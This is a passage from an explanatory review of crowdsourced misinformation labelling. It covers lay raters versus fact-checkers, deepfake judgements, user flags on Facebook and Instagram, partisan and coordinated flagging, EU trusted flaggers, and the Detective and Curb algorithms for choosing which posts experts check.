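Low-quality sources alone do not seem to explain the poor result Godel and colleagues found. On 98 articles from the same fringe sites, 19 lay raters were enough to outperform three journalists, although the journalists agreed less on these articles, which made them easier to beat. Timing remains a plausible explanation, because workers and journalists in the new study judged articles weeks or months after publication. None of these experiments had comparable crowds judge the same articles both when they were new and later.

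### Worker quality and task design

Crowds can also do badly because the workers are careless or the task is confusing. In two earlier experiments, workers on Mechanical Turk judged fact-checked statements: *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), led by researchers at the University of Udine in Italy, and *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), by Draws and others. When ten workers' ratings were averaged and reduced to true or false, the crowds judged 57.1% and 58.0% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

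In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with a new design and reached 81.7% accuracy. Elsewhere they put the accuracy of the 2022 experiment at 62.7%. They recruited 200 Americans through Prolific, a platform with a reputation for better data. Ten workers rated each of 120 PolitiFact statements from 2022, 20 from each of PolitiFact's six levels. Krippendorff's alpha between the crowd's average and the experts was 0.681, up from 0.204 and 0.065. Among the workers it was only 0.219, so the crowd did well even though its members often disagreed.

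The researchers had changed many things at once. They dropped a set of reasoning tests, cut the number of statements per worker from 11 to 8 and used PolitiFact's own scale. Workers now read the statement, searched for evidence and rated it in separate steps rather than on one screen. The researchers suspect that better workers mattered most, but they would need to test each change separately to confirm this. The experiment also does not show how well workers would judge fresh stories, because PolitiFact had already published its verdicts on all the statements.

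Choosing workers by their politics is of limited use. Democrats in Allen and colleagues' experiment agreed with fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of 26 Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced one. In the 2024 experiment, accuracy was 75.8% for Democrats, 76.1% for independents and 65.4% for Republicans, all below the full crowd's 81.7%. La Barbera and colleagues take this as evidence that political diversity improves accuracy. However, each party's members supplied only some of the ten ratings per statement, so the full crowd would probably have done better just by being larger.

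### Biases that workers share

According to La Barbera and colleagues, Draws and others found that crowd workers generally rated statements as truer than they were. Adding more workers would not fix this, because averaging more ratings does not remove a bias that the whole group shares. If the crowd is equally lenient about everything, developers can require a higher average rating before they label a statement true. That correction fails if people are more lenient about some topics than others, or about politicians they like.

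Correlation does not measure whether a crowd is consistently too lenient, because adding a point to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged. The crowds that matched fact-checkers or journalists on this measure ranked articles similarly, but they could still have rated every article as truer than the professionals did.

Workers' confidence can also be misleading. In the two earlier experiments, workers agreed less with experts on the statements they felt surer about, but in the 2024 experiment the relationship was weakly positive. Anyone using a method that turns confidence into soft labels, such as EffiARA, therefore needs to check that confident annotators are more accurate.

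Experts may share a bias too. Liberal workers agreed with the four journalists in Resnick and colleagues' study more than conservative workers did. The journalists may have shared the liberals' political bias, or the liberals may have been better informed about these stories, but the ratings do not show which explanation is correct.

The Udine researchers also tried to find out what people mean when they call a statement true. They asked workers to rate statements separately on seven dimensions: correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, the speaker's trustworthiness and informativeness. The Lowfield caption, for example, is easy to understand and precise about the day but incorrect, while a politician's statistic can be correct but incomplete.

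*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis revised in 2025 that brings together much of this work, concludes that separate dimensions make judgements easier to interpret and help models predict truthfulness. La Barbera and colleagues, who include Soprano, report however that combining the dimensions did not particularly improve predictions of experts' verdicts, and that most dimensions were positively correlated with overall truthfulness.

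Separate ratings also make the task longer. Each worker in the earlier experiments had to give 99 ratings for 11 statements, including ratings of overall truthfulness and confidence. La Barbera and colleagues suggest concentrating on accuracy (their new name for correctness) and the speaker's trustworthiness. Training a classifier on trustworthiness ratings is risky, though, because it could learn to flag certain speakers' statements regardless of their content.

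### When most of the crowd is wrong

In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) showed crowd workers 96 videos, half from each of two research collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC). Each half contained 12 authentic videos and 36 deepfakes, whose sound, pictures or both had been altered with AI. Ten workers judged each video, for a total of 960 judgements. The benchmark was each collection's own record of which videos were altered, not a fact-checker's opinion.

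| Result | AV-Deepfake1M | TMC |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements that missed an alteration | 54.7% | 36.7% |
| Altered videos that the majority missed | 72.2% | 44.4% |
| Authentic videos that the majority called altered | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Overall accuracy of the majority | 43.8% | 64.6% |

Voting made the crowd worse at catching alterations. When most people are likely to miss an alteration, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The researchers also counted ties as authentic, which added to the misses. On authentic videos, where most people were right, voting reduced false alarms from 22.5% of individual judgements to 8.3% of videos.

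The overall accuracy figures depend heavily on the mix of videos. Because three-quarters were altered, labelling every video as altered would have scored 75%. If authentic and altered videos counted equally, the crowd's accuracy would be about 60% on AV-Deepfake1M and 74% on TMC. The TMC clips had a median length of 56 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for AV-Deepfake1M, which may have given workers more chance to notice something odd. Some workers may also have missed altered speech because the instructions did not include a reminder to turn the sound on.

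The researchers then gave more weight to workers who had judged their other videos well. In the two collections, this cut the share of altered videos that the crowd missed to 63.9% and 33.3%, but raised false alarms to 25.0% and 16.7%. The change in accuracy was not statistically significant in either.

Even a perfect deepfake detector would not settle whether a post is misinformation. The Lowfield photograph is authentic, but it shows another town.

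### When lay labels are good enough

The evidence for lay labels is strongest when around ten or more attentive workers from across the political spectrum independently judge a story that is no longer new. To match several experts rather than just one, the workers also need to look for evidence about the story. It also matters that a researcher or platform assigns the stories, because organised groups can more easily distort the result when people choose what to judge, as they do when they flag posts or rate Community Notes.

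How much to spend on labels depends on what they are for. Ten quick headline ratings cost Allen and colleagues about $0.90 per article. Resnick and colleagues offered $1 for each rating that required a search, so the 16 workers needed to match three journalists would cost about $16 per article. They suggest that cheaper ratings may be enough to decide which posts fact-checkers see first, because an expert will check the result, but they favour the more expensive ratings for training data and appeals.

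The evidence does not support relying on lay labels alone for rumours in their first hours or for convincing deepfakes. It is also of limited use for other countries, since nearly all the participants were American. Balancing two parties of similar size is fairly simple, but Allen and colleagues warn that elsewhere a majority could outvote a marginalised group and label a falsehood as true. Searching may also become less useful if platforms depend on it, because propagandists could plant supporting pages for workers to find.

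*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that community efforts cannot replace fact-checkers, because politics and culture shape what people consider misleading. In the 2024 experiment, workers who agreed with other workers also tended to agree with the experts, so a project can use agreement to spot careless workers cheaply. But it cannot use agreement to find mistakes that most of the crowd shares, so it also needs to compare at least a sample of its labels with fact-checkers' verdicts.

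## What user flags tell a classifier

Users who flag posts choose what to judge, unlike the crowd workers in those experiments, who judged whatever the researchers gave them. Nobody checks that users have read a post before they flag it. A platform gets these flags free and in huge numbers, but it has to work out what they mean.

### What a flag records

When a user flags a post, the platform typically stores the post, the account that flagged it, the time and the reason the user picked from a menu. Reporting works in much the same way on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of safety settings for teenagers. Users open the reporting option, choose a reason and confirm. The study's participants mainly had trouble finding the option, which appears after a long press on TikTok and Snapchat and in a three-dot menu on Instagram and YouTube.

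This record leaves out most of what a fact-checker would want to know. If 40 people flag the Lowfield post, the platform cannot tell whether they dispute the photograph, the contamination or the claim that the company has known since Monday. Nor can it tell whether any of them checked the facts before flagging. It also has to account for audience size, because 40 flags from 2,000 viewers are a much stronger signal than 40 from 200,000. Viewers who don't flag the post may believe it, may not care or may not have found the button.

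If a reporting menu has no option for false information, or puts it at the end of a long list, some people will report a falsehood as spam. Developers who combine flags from different years or platforms therefore need to know which options users had at the time.

### From counting flags to predicting verdicts

At first, Facebook only counted flags. In *Showing Fewer Hoaxes*, Owens and Weinsberg announced in January 2015 that posts many people had reported as hoaxes would reach fewer users and carry a warning about the reports. Posts that many people had shared and then deleted would also reach fewer users. Facebook did not check whether any of these posts were false. In its tests, people reported scams and deliberately misleading stories two and a half times as often as other news links, and they tended not to report satire. Flags therefore carried some information, but a true story could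 lose reach if enough people who disliked it reported it as a hoax.

By June 2018, flags alone no longer triggered a fact-check on Facebook, which was using them as one input to a classifier. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* describes the classifier, which estimated how likely a fact-checker was to rate a post false. Its other inputs included comments expressing disbelief and whether the page sharing the post had often spread false news. Facebook used the prediction to decide which posts to send to fact-checkers, and it reduced a post's reach if they rated it false.

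This arrangement is safer because the labels come from fact-checkers. If users often flag accurate posts, the classifier can learn to give flags less weight. But it can learn only from posts that somebody selected for checking, so it may still be poor at recognising falsehoods that users rarely report.

Facebook also gave users who reported false news a score between zero and one, according to AFP's *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018). The score moved towards zero for people who repeatedly flagged accurate stories as false. Facebook used it as one of many signals to set the order in which fact-checkers received posts. The score is a simpler version of the reliability weights that dataset builders give annotators. Facebook denied a Washington Post report that it was rating users' overall trustworthiness.

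### What people reported as false news in June 2020

Outside researchers rarely see flags. Etienne and Çelebi (2023), in *Listen to What They Say*, had access because both worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. They started with 97.4 million "false news" reports that users in France, the United Kingdom and the United States filed on Facebook and Instagram between 3 June and 3 July 2020. More than 95% came from Instagram. American reports on Instagram averaged several hundred per reported post, whereas most American reports on Facebook were about different posts.

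From these, the researchers drew a sample of 11,463 items. They balanced it by the reporting users' country, gender and age, and chose items to limit duplicates. After they removed deleted posts and posts in other languages, 8,975 remained, about 1,500 for each platform in each country. Percentages from this sample do not describe the original 97.4 million reports, 85% of which came from Instagram users in the United States.

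The researchers labelled every item themselves, judging whether it could contain false news, not whether it was false. If any part of a post made a claim that somebody could reasonably dispute, they assumed the user had reported it for that reason. They ignored how hard the claim would be to check, so an accusation that a neighbour had poisoned a cat would count. The Lowfield caption would count too, even if the water were contaminated.

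Etienne and Çelebi sorted their sample into 14 subclasses, which covered disputed claims, opinions, humour, spam, other objectionable content and irrelevant posts. Disputed claims made up 41.8% of the sample. By December 2020, fact-checkers had confirmed that 17.3% of those claims were false, or about 7% of the whole sample. They divided the other 93% into four kinds of "noise".

| Group | Share of sample | What the posts contained | Likely explanation |
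|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed false news | 7% | Claims that fact-checkers had rated false | The user reported correctly |
| False noise | 35% | Other disputed claims | The user sincerely suspected a falsehood |
| Quasi-noise | 20% | Spam, scams and other rule-breaking content | The user chose the wrong category |
| Soft noise | 3% | Mixed cases, such as some jokes and personal accusations | Unclear |
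| Hard noise | 34% | Mostly opinions and irrelevant posts | The user disliked the post or its author |

The paper describes four profiles of people who report posts. Some want moderators to act on false news. Others want to annoy the post's author, which would explain why people reported happy couples and gym selfies as false news. A third group reports content that is objectionable for another reason, such as nudity or a scam. The last group wants to draw attention to a troubling situation, such as a post accusing a named person of assault.

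Etienne and Çelebi conclude that these profiles explain 55% of the inaccuracy in reports. That figure is the sum of false noise and quasi-noise, which they associate with only two profiles: people who report suspected false news and people who choose the wrong category. The 55% is a share of the whole sample; as a share of the reports that fact-checkers had not confirmed, it would be about 59%.

Both the 7% and the 35% are uncertain. Fact-checkers had not reviewed every item, so more than 7% may have been false. Some users in the "false noise" group may have known a claim was true and reported it because they disliked it. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell these users from sincere ones.

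Frequent flaggers can be reliable. One Instagram user filed 1,175 reports on 37 posts in three months. Ten of those posts were in the sample, and fact-checkers had confirmed eight of the ten as misinformation. But because the user reported the same posts repeatedly, a system that only counted reports would have greatly overstated how many people objected.

### Differences between countries and platforms

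On French Instagram, 58% of the sampled items were spam, scams or fake offers. Obviously false or doubtful claims were half as common in the French Facebook sample as in the American one, and about a seventh as common in the French Instagram sample as in its American counterpart. Etienne and Çelebi infer that less misinformation was circulating in France. The French were not simply reporting less, since Instagram users in all three countries reported similar numbers of distinct posts relative to audience size. However, flags reflect what users notice and object to, which may differ from what is circulating.

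In the United States, people reported similar material on both platforms, but on Instagram the researchers also noticed memes, jokes and songs that alluded to a well-known hoax without stating it. Software that looks for explicit claims could easily miss such posts, so flags from people who recognise the allusion are especially useful for catching them.

### Sorting reports without reading the posts

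Etienne and Çelebi next tested whether a classifier could sort the Instagram items by their reports alone. They used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The model's ten inputs were reporting signals from categories such as false news, spam, hate speech and "I don't like it". It had no information about the posts' content, their authors or the people who reported them.

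The researchers trained the model on 4,056 items and held back a tenth of the collection for testing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 for finding disputed claims and 0.63 for finding misfiled reports, which are posts such as spam that belonged with other moderators. Training on one country at a time worked better, with scores reaching 0.72 for disputed claims in the United States and 0.84 for misfiled reports in France.

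The French score is less impressive than it looks. At least 58% of French Instagram items were misfiled, so a model that labeled every item as misfiled would score about 0.73. Each country's test set also had only about 150 items. The results suggest that the mix of reporting categories can help send posts to the right reviewers, but the researchers didn't test whether flags can separate true posts from false ones.

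Disputed claims also tended to attract more "false news" reports than spam or irrelevant posts did. Below 20,000 reports, however, the total did little to distinguish disputed claims from opinions and jokes, so a platform that waited for a clear signal would often act too late.

### Why people flag and what they expect

Etienne and Çelebi had to guess people's motives from the posts they reported. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged something, most of them from marginalised groups. The interviews covered harmful content in general, such as racism and harassment, so they are only indirect evidence about misinformation.

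The interviewees mostly relied on their own sense of right and wrong, then looked for the menu category that fitted best. Few had read the platform's rules. More than half thought every user had a duty to flag harmful posts, often to protect other people. When friends asked them to report something, most looked at the post before deciding, but one man said he might flag it without checking. He also "liked" offensive posts in the hope that they would spread, attract more flags and force the platform to act. A classifier that treated his likes as approval would misinterpret them.

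Interviewees wanted to know what had happened to their reports, and many became less willing to flag after hearing nothing or seeing the post stay up. One woman didn't report a post that accused a sexual assault victim of lying, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. A fall in flags can therefore mean that users have given up on reporting, even if harmful posts are as common as before.

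Better reporting forms might help. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, asked 2,936 Americans to report one of seven rule-breaking posts, using one of 54 versions of a form. Nearly a quarter chose to report the false claim that drinking bleach prevents COVID-19. People felt more able to express their objections when the form had a text box, and found the process more transparent when the form displayed the rules. In their comments, participants also asked to be told the outcome and to have protection against false flags.

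The survey measured how fair the forms seemed, but not whether they produced more accurate flags. A text box could still collect information that a menu cannot. For example, someone who recognised the Lowfield photograph could name the town where it was taken, which would save the fact-checker time.

### Politics and flagging

If people mainly flag news that conflicts with their politics, flags could point fact-checkers towards reliable outlets. Coscia and Rossi (2020), in *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging*, found a pattern like this among Italian links widely shared on Facebook from January 2017 to June 2018. Nine of the ten most reported sites were major newspapers or news sites, and the other was satirical. Fact-checkers had found the news stories from these sites to be true. But the data measured flags only indirectly, by recording which links Facebook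 had sent to fact-checkers. The sample was also limited to popular links, which favours large outlets.

Coscia and Rossi built a simulation to explain the pattern. Each source has a political position from −1 to 1 and a truthfulness score from 0 to 1, and each reader has a political position. A reader's objection to a story is:

objection = political distance / (truthfulness + political distance)

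In the simulation, readers flag a story if their objection to it exceeds a threshold and share it if their objection is low enough. Suppose the threshold for flagging is 0.4. A reader at 0.8 sees an accurate story, with a truthfulness of 1, from a neutral newspaper. The objection is 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44, so the reader flags it. A reader at 0.7 sees a story with a truthfulness of 0.2 from a partisan site at 0.8. The objection is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33, so the reader doesn't flag the false story. A neutral reader would flag it but rarely sees it, because simulated readers mostly follow sources and befriend people who share their politics.

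Neutral, accurate sources therefore collect most of the flags. The simulation shows that political bias could produce the Italian pattern, but some of the result follows from its assumptions. It assumes that neutral sources are more truthful and that readers never flag a story, however false, from a source whose politics exactly match their own.

Real people paid more attention to truth in an experiment reported in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 2,380 Americans 80 headlines: 30 true news stories, 30 false ones and 20 entertainment items. Participants flagged anything they thought false or misleading and had to explain each flag. They most often flagged false headlines that conflicted with their politics, then false headlines that suited their politics. They flagged true headlines from the other side far less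 often.

The researchers also ranked participants by political motivation, which combined dislike of the other party, strong views on issues and political knowledge. The more motivated half produced 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines. The other half produced 5,305, of which 61.5% were on false headlines. Excluding the more motivated half would have removed about two-thirds of the flags, and the remaining flags would have been less accurate, even though the excluded users were more biased against the other side. In the Community Notes pilot on X, more partisan users also contributed more, with no clear difference in accuracy.

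The share of flags that are correct would be much lower on a real platform, where false posts are rarer. The more motivated half of participants flagged about 22% of the false headlines and 4% of the others. If only one post in 100 were false, the same rates would mean that about 5% of their flags were correct. The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a post is true. Although the researchers had asked participants to look for false headlines, 30.7% flagged nothing. Having to write an explanation probably discouraged some of them.

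Related evidence comes from reports of hate and abuse. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2026) describes five experiments run in 2023 with American participants. In the first, 316 Democrats and Republicans read abusive and mildly critical comments about one of the parties. They flagged only 1.3% of the criticism, but 50.5% of the abuse aimed at their own party and 43.8% of the abuse aimed at the other. Republicans accounted for that difference. In experiments on vaccination, climate change and abortion, people also flagged more of the abuse aimed at their own side. Across all five experiments, the gap for abuse ranged from 3.8 to 11.7 percentage points, and it was smallest when participants saw attacks on both sides together.

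Whether a comment was abusive thus affected flagging much more than group loyalty did. This may not hold for misinformation, because readers often cannot recognise a falsehood from its wording as they can a threat, and may rely more on their politics when the truth is unclear.

### Coordinated false flagging

Some groups report posts they know are acceptable. Organisers share a link to the target, tell supporters which reason to choose and ask them to report it at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues cite celebrity fans on the Chinese platform Weibo who publicly organised to report criticism of their idols. One of their interviewees described friends whose accounts were suspended after hostile groups falsely reported them for spam or other offences.

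A system that acts on the number of flags, as Facebook's did in 2015, is easy to attack in this way. Platforms can look for sudden bursts of reports from connected accounts, but sincere users also coordinate. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees reported a post after a friend who was upset by it asked a group chat to report it.

The same burst of flags could come from Lowfield residents who know the rumour is false or, if the water really were contaminated, from company supporters trying to bury a true complaint. A burst is therefore a good reason to review the post quickly, but not to reduce its reach before that review.

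### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle content, requires platforms to deal with notices of illegal content from "trusted flaggers" before ordinary users' flags. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) explain how this works in *There is literally zero funding*. To become a trusted flagger, an organisation applies to a national regulator and must show that it has expertise in a particular kind of illegal content, is independent of platforms and reports accurately. Trusted flaggers publish annual reports on their work, and the regulator can suspend or withdraw their status if their notices are inaccurate or poorly supported.

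There were 46 trusted flaggers when the researchers began recruiting in autumn 2025, and regulators had approved ten more by the time the researchers wrote the paper. Representatives of seven organisations described a heavy workload with no extra resources. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application, which took six or seven months. Legal scholars have warned that the system could lead platforms to remove too much content, and that public authorities acting as trusted flaggers could use it to censor speech indirectly.

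Trusted flaggers can report misinformation under this system only when it is also illegal. The Lowfield rumour would not qualify just because it was false, but it might if it broke a national law, such as one on defamation. Trusted flaggers' reports should be more reliable than ordinary flags, but developers cannot use them directly as misinformation labels. This is because many of the reports concern true but illegal content, such as a genuine advertisement for a banned product, and most lawful falsehoods will never be reported this way.

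## Weighting flaggers and choosing which posts experts see

Trusted flaggers get their status from a regulator, but a platform can also identify accurate flaggers itself by comparing users' past flags with fact-checkers' verdicts. It then gives more weight to flags from the more accurate users. Facebook did this in 2018 with a score for people who reported false news. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, more recent system, X's "requester helpfulness scores".

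Weighting matters because flags are noisy and expert checks are scarce. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's spring 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million monthly posts per reviewer. Most of those reviewers are moderators, and fact-checkers are far scarcer. If a platform waits for more flags before choosing what to check, more people see the false posts each hour. Late corrections also reach fewer of the people who need them. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that Community Notes often appear hours after interest in a post has peaked.

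Two research teams described this problem mathematically at about the same time. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2018) presented Detective, an algorithm that learns how reliable each user is. *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News* (Kim, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) presented Curb, which treats all users alike and focuses on when to check a post.

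### How Detective weighs a flag

Detective describes each user with two numbers:

- a, the chance that the user flags a post they see if it is false
- b, the chance that the user leaves a post alone if it is true

Weighting a person's flags requires both a, the share of false posts they flag, and b, the share of true posts they leave unflagged. Someone who flags everything has a = 1 but b = 0, so their flags carry no information about which posts are false.

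The algorithm starts from a prior, the share of posts that are false in general, and updates it with Bayes' rule. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the post is false divided by the probability that it is true:

odds after flags = prior odds × a / (1 − b) for each user who flagged × (1 − a) / b for each user who saw the post and didn't flag

Suppose 20% of posts are false, so the prior odds that a post is false are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Three people see the Lowfield post. A reliable user (0.9, 0.9) and a user who flags at random (0.5, 0.5) both flag it. A third user, who is usually wrong (0.1, 0.1), doesn't flag it.

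| User | Action | Chance of this if false | Chance of this if true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Flagged | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Random | Flagged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Usually wrong | Did not flag | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

The new odds are 0.25 × 9 × 1 × 9 = 20.25, which is a probability of 20.25 / 21.25, or about 0.95. The random user's flag has no effect, and the third user's silence raises the odds as much as the reliable user's flag does.

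If the platform instead assumed that all three users were (0.6, 0.6), each flag would multiply the odds by 1.5 and the silence would multiply them by 0.67, giving odds of 0.375 and a probability of about 0.27. The same two flags can therefore mean that a post is almost certainly false or that it is probably true, depending on who sent them.

Most people who don't flag a post have scrolled past it, so the model includes a probability that a user pays no attention. A user who is right 90% of the time but examines only one post in ten flags 9% of false posts and 1% of true ones, so their flag still multiplies the odds that a post is false by 9. When they don't flag a post, those odds are multiplied by 0.91 / 0.99, or 0.92, which is almost no evidence.

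Detective doesn't send experts the posts most likely to be false. It ranks them by the number of people a check can be expected to save from seeing a false post:

priority = probability that the post is false × number of people who would still see it

If another 1,000 people would see the Lowfield post, its priority is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. A second post has only a 0.27 probability of being false, but another 10,000 people would see it, so its priority is 2,700 and it goes first. This ranking is meant to reduce exposure to false posts. A developer who wanted as many false examples as possible for a training set would rank by probability alone.

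### Why the best estimate of each user is not enough

The platform does not know any user's a and b, so it estimates them from posts that experts have checked. For each user, Detective counts how many of the false posts they flagged and how many of the true ones they did not flag. Estimates from short records are very uncertain. If a user flagged three of the four false posts they saw, the best single estimate of a is 0.75, but someone who flags half of all false posts would produce the same record a quarter of the time.

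Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that using the best current estimate of every user's accuracy, and updating it after each verdict, can fail indefinitely. In their proof, the platform knows that one of two users is slightly better than chance. The other is either always right or always wrong, but the platform has no idea which, so its best estimate of that user's accuracy is 0.5 and it ignores their flags.

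Suppose that the two users see different posts of equal reach, the first flags something every day, and experts can check one post a day. The platform will always choose a post that the first user flagged, because it has weak evidence about that post and none about the others. Experts then never check a post that the second user has seen, so the platform never learns that the second user is always right. (A user who is always wrong would be just as useful, because the platform could reverse each judgement.) The platform loses a similar amount every day, so its total loss grows in proportion to time.

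To avoid this trap, the platform has to use some checks to learn about users, even when other posts look like better choices. Detective does this by posterior sampling. Before each round, it randomly draws values of a and b for every user, favouring those that best fit the user's record. It then ranks the posts as if those values were correct. In the two-user example, the draw makes the second user either always right or always wrong. In both cases their judgements strongly affect the ranking, so one of their posts goes to an expert, whose verdict shows which is true.

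For real users, the draws vary widely while the record is short and less as it grows, so the experimenting fades on its own. In a simplified version of the problem, where a check is only useful in the round a post appears, Tschiatschek and colleagues show that the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds about double the loss, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. However, their bound contains a constant that could grow exponentially with the number of users and posts, so it guarantees that Detective learns eventually, but not that it would learn quickly on a large platform.

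### Detective in simulation

The researchers tested Detective on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users with 88,234 connections, but simulated all the activity on it. In each of 100 rounds, 25 new stories started to spread and experts checked five. About 20% of stories were false. A third of users were good at flagging (0.9, 0.9), a third flagged at random and a third were "spammers" (0.1, 0.1).

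Detective performed almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that was told which stories were false, and its results converged to those of a version given every user's true reliability. Choosing stories at random, or by expected reach alone, did clearly worse. Detective also used flags effectively when most users rarely paid attention.

In another test, all users were either good flaggers or spammers. Detective stayed effective even when spammers were the majority, while an algorithm that rated everyone (0.6, 0.6) got worse as the share of good users fell. No algorithm could tell a dishonest majority from an honest one using flags alone, but a few expert verdicts let Detective learn which users are usually wrong. It can then treat a spammer's flag as evidence that a story is true.

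The result is weaker evidence about real attacks than it seems. The spammers were wrong at the same rate on every story, which made them easy to identify. An attacker who flags accurately most of the time and lies about one politician would be much harder to detect. The simulation also allowed five expert checks a round, almost enough to cover every false story, while experts on a real platform can check only a tiny fraction of false stories.

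### How Curb decides when to check

Detective chooses which stories to send to experts at the end of each round, such as a day. Kim and colleagues instead treat time as continuous and ask how long to wait before sending a story to experts. Each new viewer gives the platform a little more evidence by flagging the story or not, but if the story is false, one more person has been exposed to it.

Curb gives every story a checking rate, which is the chance per hour that the platform sends it to an expert. The researchers penalise both exposure to misinformation and checking, in each case by the square of the rate, and derive the checking rate that minimises the expected total:

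checking rate = (1 / √q) × [p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × (α + flags) / (α + β + views)] × new views per hour

Here p₁ is the probability that a story is false given that a viewer flagged it, and p₀ is the probability given that a viewer didn't. The platform estimates both from stories that experts have already checked. The constants α and β stop the first few flags from having too much effect. With α = 1 and β = 19, if the first viewer flags a story, its flagging share is 2/21, or about 10%, instead of 100%. The constant q is the cost of checking, and quadrupling it halves every story's rate.

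In the researchers' main tests, 30% of viewers flagged a false story and 1% flagged a genuine one. If 15% of stories are false, p₁ is about 0.84 and p₀ about 0.11. If the Lowfield post has 1,000 views and 50 flags and is gaining 200 views an hour, the expression in square brackets is 0.11 + 0.73 × 0.05, or about 0.15. Multiplying this by the 200 new views an hour gives about 29. For another story with 1,000 views and 10 flags that is gaining 2,000 views an hour, the result is about 236. If √q is 1,000 and nothing changes, the Lowfield post will wait 34 hours on average and the other story about four.

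Curb uses the current rate to draw a random time for the check, then moves it earlier if flags or shares raise the rate. It may move the check later when people see the story without flagging it. If the time moves past the end of the period, the story never goes to an expert.

The formula gives reach far more influence than flags. Flags can raise a story's checking rate at most about eightfold, by raising the bracketed term from 0.11 to 0.84, while one story may spread thousands of times faster than another. Flags have less influence partly because Curb averages what each viewer's reaction implies, whereas Detective multiplies the evidence. If 30 of the first 100 viewers flagged a story, and they flagged independently, the story would be almost certainly false under Bayes' rule, but Curb's bracketed term would be only about 0.3. Kim and colleagues see it as a strength that Curb is cautious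 about viral stories even when the evidence against them is weak, but experts also end up checking many popular true stories.

### Curb on Twitter and Weibo stories

Kim and colleagues tested Curb on records of how real stories had spread. After filtering, they had 7 false and 39 genuine stories from Twitter, and 23 false and 133 genuine ones from Weibo. The records included posts and shares but not views or flags, so they simulated the views and flags, generating about 313,000 views for Twitter and just over a million for Weibo.

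They compared Curb with three simpler methods. One checked a story once it had a set number of flags, another used the ratio of flags to views, and a third used only how fast the story was spreading. In most cases, Curb prevented more exposure to false stories than these methods, and it did about as well as a version that knew each story's true flagging rate. Unlike the simpler methods, it often caught false stories before they went viral.

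Simple thresholds are still in use. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) reports that X shows users' note requests to its top note writers when the post is less than 24 hours old and has at least four requests and at least one for every 25,000 views. The requests-per-view minimum corrects for audience size, but the rule does not depend on who made the requests.

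Three choices made Curb's tests easier than real moderation:

- The simulated users flagged very well, better than even the more politically motivated participants in Martel and colleagues' headline experiment. Kim and colleagues found that Curb prevented less exposure when viewers missed more false stories.
- Experts had plenty of time. When the researchers compared the timing of checks, the methods sent about 15 of the 46 Twitter stories and 64 of the 156 Weibo stories to experts, more than twice the number that were false.
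- The filtering removed every story with more than 3,000 posts or shares, so the tests left out the most viral rumours, on which a check could prevent the most harm.

### When flags are not independent

Detective can use Bayes' rule to multiply users' evidence only if the users judge posts independently. Suppose that ten users, each rated (0.6, 0.6), flag a post with a prior of 0.2. If their judgements are independent, the odds that the post is false are 0.25 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 14, which is a probability of 94%. If nine of them copied the first, the ten flags contain only as much information as one, and the probability is 27%.

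Coordinated flagging violates this assumption. Detective learns about each user separately, so it cannot detect that the same ten accounts always flag together. If those accounts have good records, weighting makes the problem worse, because the algorithm counts the same trusted opinion ten times. Mistakes that users share for other reasons, such as politics, have the same effect.

Curb's averaging gives some protection against copied flags, since ten of them among 1,000 viewers raise the flagging share by only one percentage point. A group can still have a large effect on a post that few others have seen.

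Both algorithms also treat every story as separate. If 20 people post the Lowfield rumour, flags on one copy don't count against the other 19. Tschiatschek and colleagues say their model would be easy to extend to repeated stories, but the platform would first have to recognise the copies, including reworded ones.

### When experts are wrong or slow

In both models, the expert's verdict is always correct, but Allen and colleagues found that real fact-checkers often disagree with one another. A wrong verdict mislabels the post and distorts the records of the people who flagged it.

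Suppose 20% of a platform's posts are false, and experts check a random sample and judge 90% of both true and false posts correctly. They will correctly rate 18% of the sampled posts false and wrongly rate another 8% false. Of these, a user who is always right flags only the 18%, so they seem to have missed 8 of every 26 false posts, and the platform estimates a at 0.69 instead of 1. Because most posts are true, even a small error rate on them greatly lowers the estimate.

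Random errors like these make good users look worse. A bias that experts share is more troubling. Detective measures users' agreement with the experts, which is the same as accuracy only when the experts are right, so users with the same bias will seem especially reliable and gain weight.

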